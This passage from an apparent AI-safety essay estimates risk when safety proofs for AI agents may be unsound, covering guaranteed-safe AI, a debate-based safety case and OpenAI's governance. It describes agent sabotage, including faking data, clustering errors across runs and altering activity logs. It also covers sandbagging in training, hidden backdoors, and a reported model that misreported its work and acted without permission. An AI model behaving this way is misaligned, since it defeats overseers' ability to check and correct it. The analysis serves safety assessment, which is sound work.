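$$P(\text{harm}) \approx 0.000001 \times 0.95 + 0.01 \times 0.05 \approx 0.0005.$$

This is 5 in 10,000, about 500 times the bound, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. Changing one number at a time shows where further work would help.

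| Change | Yearly risk |
|---|---|
| None | 5.0 in 10,000 |
| Bound of one in a billion | 5.0 in 10,000 |
| Confidence of 99 per cent | 1.0 in 10,000 |
| Risk of 0.1 per cent if the argument fails | 0.5 in 10,000 |

Testing the premises would help the customer, but a tighter bound would barely help. A nightly backup that the agent cannot reach would also help, because it limits the damage even if a premise is false.

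The correction matters mainly for very small bounds. With a bound of 10 per cent and a risk of 30 per cent if the argument fails, the total is 11 per cent, which would hardly change anyone's decision.

Ord and colleagues reason that an unsound argument for a tiny risk is more likely to have underestimated the risk than overestimated it, because almost any other value is higher. They also apply their method to itself. A reader who gives the method only a 10 per cent chance of being right, and otherwise accepts the bound, still gets a risk of about 0.5 in 10,000 for the coding agent, which is 50 times the bound.

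Their main test case is the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, but they also describe a flaw in the safety report for an older accelerator, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in the United States. A key analysis used about 30 steps to put the chance of an accident that destroys the Earth below 2 in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3 per cent. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found the flaw. The analysis relied on the Earth's survival so far, which is weaker evidence of safety than it seems because nobody is left to observe a planet that did not survive. Their corrected estimate was even lower, below one in a trillion per year, so the flaw was harmless, but nobody could have known that before it was found.

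### Where the 95 per cent could come from

An assessor can build up the figure from its parts. Suppose the theorem has four premises, and the assessor gives each premise, and the proof, a 1 per cent chance of being wrong. By the union bound, the chance that at least one of these is wrong is at most 5 per cent. If one premise is listed as only "plausible" in the table of premises and has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong, that chance rises to as much as 24 per cent, and the yearly risk to about 24 in 10,000.

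Published error rates give a rough starting point for estimating the chance that a proof is wrong. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious flaws is higher. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 per cent of the statistical results contained errors. One per cent is therefore optimistic for a proof that nobody outside the team has read. The proofs for Adam, AMSGrad and the first Statistical Gödel Machine all had gaps, but we know about these cases because someone found the gaps, so they do not provide an error rate. Machine-checking a proof can justify a much lower error rate for its inferences, but not for its definitions.

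A track record could support the probability assigned to the premises. To show with 95 per cent confidence that premises of a certain kind hold at least 95 per cent of the time, an assessor would need 59 comparable, independent cases, with the premises holding in every one. Even a handful of such cases would be hard to find for self-modifying systems. Testing the premises directly is more realistic, but the assessor would still need judgement to turn a test result into a probability.

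Confidence can also fall as the system changes, even if the theorem stays the same. If each accepted edit has a 0.1 per cent chance of breaking a premise, 95 per cent confidence in the first version falls to about 86 per cent after 100 edits. The yearly risk is then about 14 in 10,000.

All these inputs are uncertain, but leaving them out means assuming that the argument cannot fail. In an extreme example, *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) cites a physicist's spoken estimate that the probability of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider is less than $10^{-40}$, but no human argument is reliable enough to support a figure that low. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares AI risk with the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, argues that decision-makers have to work with imprecise and contested expert judgements when they cannot avoid a choice.

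A range shows the uncertainty better than a single figure. If confidence in the argument is between 80 and 99 per cent, and the yearly risk if the argument is wrong is between 0.1 and 10 per cent, the overall yearly risk is between about 1 in 90,000 and 1 in 50. That range is too wide for setting an insurance premium. But even its lowest value is about eleven times the bound of one in a million, so a report that gives only the bound would mislead its readers.

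### Guaranteed safe AI

One response is to make the formal argument cover as much of the world as possible. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls for systems with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

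For the coding agent, the world model might describe what each command does to the files, the database and the backups. The specification might be that no command changes the database unless a backup less than an hour old exists. The verifier would prove this for every command the agent can issue. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept weaker guarantees, such as a sound upper limit on the probability of a violation, or an estimate that converges as the verifier gets more computing time.

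Dalrymple and colleagues argue against relying on tests alone because tests can reveal failures but cannot rule them out. OpenAI and outside testers evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Inputs also change over time, partly because AI systems change the world they work in. Dalrymple and colleagues cite bridges as a precedent for better theory. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, compared with less than 0.4 per cent per decade after engineers understood structures better. But engineers could check their theory against many existing bridges, so the precedent gives less support to a theorem about a system that has not been built.

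The usual objection is that nobody can write the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues require it to cover every future effect that matters for the specification. If a misleading message from the coding agent could lead an employee to delete the database, the model must include how employees react to messages. The stability proofs for adaptive controllers failed because their models left out something far simpler, a fast lag in the machine.

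The specification raises a similar difficulty. A rule such as "never cause harm" requires formal definitions of harm and causation, and Dalrymple and colleagues concede that neither is easy to write in general. They suggest using several specifications at once, or definitions of harm that apply only in one context. They also propose building the world model to deliberately overestimate what could go wrong. If the model treats any outgoing message as a possible cause of the worst outcome, the verifier blocks all messages, which is safe but means the agent cannot ask a customer what the bug is.

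These replies are convincing for a narrow interface, such as a fixed list of database commands. For an agent that talks to people and writes arbitrary programs, the proof either depends on a doubtful model or holds only if the agent is barred from much of its work. Dalrymple took the approach to the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, whose Safeguarded AI programme funds tools for world models and proofs. Better tools would make proofs easier to produce but would not by themselves show that a world model is accurate.

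### Relying on experiments

Others hold that useful proofs about large learned systems are out of reach. Nobody has a formal definition of a good repair or an honest answer, and training produces billions of weights that no engineer designed. The bounds theorists can prove for such networks are often too loose to help choose between two versions. Experiments can find faults without such definitions. For example, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after internal tests. As Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission.

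But a test result also depends on premises. Suppose 30,000 clean runs put the coding agent's yearly risk below 1 in 10,000, the assessor is 95 per cent sure that the runs represent real use, and the risk is 1 per cent if they do not. The total risk is then about 6 in 10,000, nearly the same as for the theorem, even though the theorem's bound is much smaller. Better tests of whether the runs represent real use would reduce this total far more than another 30,000 runs of the same kind.

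The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. Dalrymple and colleagues accept a quantitative case based on tests, theory or both, although they expect tests alone to be insufficient for more dangerous systems.

### The debate-based safety case

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how a proof and measurements could support each other. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The one in this paper concerns a hypothetical agent that does AI research inside the company that built it. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours in a datacentre with no outside connection and sends back a research paper, and then the developers reset the datacentre. The main danger is sabotage, such as faking experimental data.

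People may be unable to judge such work directly, so the developers train the agent through debate. One copy, the prover, breaks its answer into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, assigns probabilities to them. A model that imitates human judges decides only the last, smallest questions. The argument that the trained agent is safe has four main claims:

1. Training has brought both debaters close to their best possible play.
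2. At that point, the agent gives wrong answers in at most a small share $\varepsilon'$ of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the share of errors below a slightly higher limit, $\varepsilon$.
4. An agent with that many errors cannot cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

The second claim relies on an imaginary procedure, $M$, that works through every possible argument and counterargument and asks a judge about each. $M$ has far too many steps to run in practice. A debate follows only one path through the tree of arguments, just as a game of Go follows one path through the tree of possible moves, but the outcome between two strong players is evidence of what searching the whole tree would show. The developers would have to prove that debate gives nearly the same answers as $M$, and then show that $M$ is mostly right.

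| Step | Planned support | State in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters with realistic computing power can play near their best | Proof | Open for the new debate protocol |
| Training has levelled off | Measurement | Developers can observe it |
| It has levelled off at the best play | Theory and measurement | No reliable method |
| Debate gives nearly the same answers as $M$ | Proof | Expected from a protocol not yet published |
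| Human judges are accurate enough | Trial debates | Few results |
| Small errors do not change the answers of $M$ | None yet | Evidence box left blank |
| Errors do not increase during use | Continued training | Needs a check that the training works as intended |
| The remaining errors do little harm | Threat modelling and calculation | Depends on isolation between runs |

The third row concerns the risk that the agent might deliberately avoid a winning strategy so that training never reinforces it. A theorem about the best play would then describe a state that the agent never reached. Buhl and colleagues suggest several tests. In one, developers would freeze the prover and train the estimator further. If the prover's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that it had not been holding back. Buhl and colleagues call the lack of a robust method a major gap.

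The guarantee is asymptotic, so it also needs numbers. In one version of the argument, the total loss compared with a fully aligned agent is of the order of

$$\rho k\sqrt{T} + \rho\varepsilon' T,$$

where $\rho$ is the most that a single decision can cost, $k$ is the delay before retraining, and $T$ is the number of decisions. Let $k$ be 100 decisions and the hidden constant 1. After 10,000 decisions, the first term alone allows an average loss of $\rho$ per decision, which excludes nothing. After a million decisions it allows $0.1\rho$. The second term never averages out, so a wrong answer in 1 per cent of cases continues to cost up to $0.01\rho$ per decision.

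The fourth claim depends heavily on how errors cluster. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per run, 1 per cent of its actions are bad, and effective sabotage requires 30 bad actions. If errors are independent, the probability that a run contains 30 or more is about 1 in 5 million. But an agent that concentrates its errors in one run in three could make 30 in each of those runs with the same overall error rate. Without independence, the error rate therefore guarantees only that this probability is at most 1 in 3. Buhl and colleagues therefore require the runs to be isolated and list coordination between runs as a way the argument could fail. Limiting the errors in each run, rather than the average across runs, would also help.

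Another difficulty is that continued training changes the agent. Buhl and colleagues note that the agent may become more capable during use and then need fewer bad actions to do serious damage. If so, the number 30 would need a new justification. The third and fourth claims fail where even a few mistakes could be catastrophic, and Buhl and colleagues have only early ideas for repairing them.

They conclude that developers cannot yet make a strong alignment argument in this way, but suggest combining it with other arguments, such as tests of behaviour or of the model's internal workings. If two independent arguments each have a 5 per cent chance of being unsound, the chance that both are unsound is 0.25 per cent. If the yearly risk in that case is 1 per cent, the contribution to the overall yearly risk is 0.25 in 10,000, compared with 5 in 10,000 for a single argument. But if both arguments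 rely on the same activity logs, and there is a 1 per cent chance that the agent can alter them, that shared weakness alone contributes 1 in 10,000.

### A grading scale for claims

The following scale relates the evidence for a guarantee to the decisions it can support. The suggested wording is for the coding agent.

| Grade | Evidence | Decision it can support | Wording for a report |
|---|---|---|---|
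| 0 | Nobody can restate the claim as a theorem | None | "The developers call the agent provably safe but name no quantity, limit or premises." |
| 1 | The theorem is clear, but the proof is unchecked | Further research | "The developers offer a proof that no outsider has checked." |
| 2 | The proof is sound, but the premises are untested | Further research, starting with the premises | "If the four premises hold, at most 1 per cent of repairs break another feature. Nobody has tested the premises." |
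| 3 | The premises held in measurements on a small system | A contained trial of the full system | "The premises held in a smaller agent. Nobody knows whether they hold in this one." |
| 4 | The premises and predictions held in measurements on the system itself | Limited deployment where people can reverse the harm | "In version 12, all four premises passed their tests, and the failure rate stayed below the predicted limit." |
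| 5 | An independent team repeated those measurements | Wider deployment under the tested conditions | "A second team, using its own test data, obtained the same results for version 12." |

The weakest premise determines a claim's grade. If three premises passed tests on the full system and the fourth has held only in a small system, the claim gets a 3. If a premise is known to be false, the claim gets no grade, and the report should state that the theorem does not apply. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem for the Gödel machine gets at most a 2 for any real machine. The debate-based case could get at most a 1 in May 2025 because its central proofs were still missing.

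An edit to the agent can lower a claim's grade. If the agent rewrites its training script, a premise that the update rule never changes is false, and measurements from the old version may no longer apply. The claim keeps its grade only if someone repeats the affected tests or proves that the edit preserves the premises. A report should therefore state which version of the agent it covers.

Results from a small system can justify a larger experiment, as long as the larger experiment's containment does not depend on the claim under test. OpenAI took a step of this kind in August 2026, when it kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful behaviour) on hold and used smaller runs to study the model's behaviour and check its safeguards. But some premises may fail only at full size. For example, results from a small model that cannot recognise when it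 is being tested give little information about a larger model that can.

Assessors also have to weigh the grade against the possible harm. An agent that only suggests repairs to a careful human reviewer may be acceptable with no guarantee. But if the risk of disaster is 1 per cent when the argument is wrong, even 99.9 per cent confidence in the argument leaves a risk of about 1 in 100,000. That may be too high for an irreversible disaster, even with a grade of 5.

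### When theory alone can settle the question

A valid impossibility result can be decisive without any experiment if its premises hold. For example, if edits can be arbitrary programs and safety depends on what they compute, Rice's theorem lets an assessor reject a supposedly perfect safety checker without running it. The theorem does not apply if the agent can only switch among seven settings, because someone could examine all seven.

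By the rule of three, 300 runs without a failure cannot establish a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, however carefully the developer conducted them.

Dalrymple and colleagues mention backdoors that are cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger. If the cryptography is secure, no feasible amount of ordinary testing can show that a model has no such backdoor. But the security of most cryptography is a well-supported conjecture that has not been proven.

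Theory can also settle a positive claim when every premise is true by construction and someone can verify this by inspection. For example, a program with no instruction for deleting files won't delete any, as long as nothing else can change the program. That last condition is the difficult one for most self-modifying systems.

### What developers and regulators ask for

OpenAI published guidelines on 29 September 2026 for reinforcement-learning runs with frontier models, the most capable ones. The guidelines call for a structured safety argument before each run. According to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, an article on the Chinese news site IT之家, several senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, should each be able to veto the run. The executives in charge would answer for the safety argument in their performance reviews. The run should pause automatically if nobody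 acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

Some of the guidelines protect the evidence. As The Indian Express reported in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI recommends storing records of agents' activity so that nobody can alter them, and tracking whether models recognise that they are in a test. The guidelines do not cover deployment. OpenAI describes full safety cases as "an aspirational north star" and concedes that they are difficult to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

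Mowshowitz welcomes the list but doubts that completing all of it would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. He would also count an attempt at harmful behaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. Counting attempts would help test a bound on rare harm, because attempts are more common than successes and reveal a false premise sooner.

None of these reported guidelines requires a theorem. A developer with an untested bound could still use it as one part of the safety argument and list its premises among the remaining risks. A reviewer with a veto could then see what the bound depends on.

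By November, OpenAI had put some of this into practice. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it goes to customers. OpenAI also signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Apollo Research will assess four claims, including that training did not reward subversion and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

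These assessments could find errors that the company missed, but they would not automatically justify a grade of 5. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* points out that OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, and that the access falls short of the employee-level access OpenAI CEO Sam Altman promised. Apollo may explain how any removals limit its conclusions. An assessor who relies on such a report should check whether the outside team ran its own tests or only reviewed the company's.

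Legal duties and company rules focus on assessing and reducing risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for California's frontier AI law and the EU AI Act, covers models in external use and, in some cases, internal models that might circumvent oversight. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "Critical" capability level needs safeguards during development, even if the company never plans to release it. This matters for self-modifying systems because they can do damage while still in the laboratory. There is still no agreed standard for the evidence. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) described the methods as at an early stage, and in September 2026 OpenAI was still calling for shared definitions of "high-quality evidence", as Business Today reported in *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*.

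A later proposal would tie the duty to provide evidence to a model's capability. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggest that companies show they have adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass a set capability limit. They would measure capability mainly by perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. It would also miss edits to an agent's scaffold. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved its benchmark score while using the same language model, so the model's perplexity did not change. For such a system, the duty to provide new evidence would have to depend on the edits or on the whole agent's performance.
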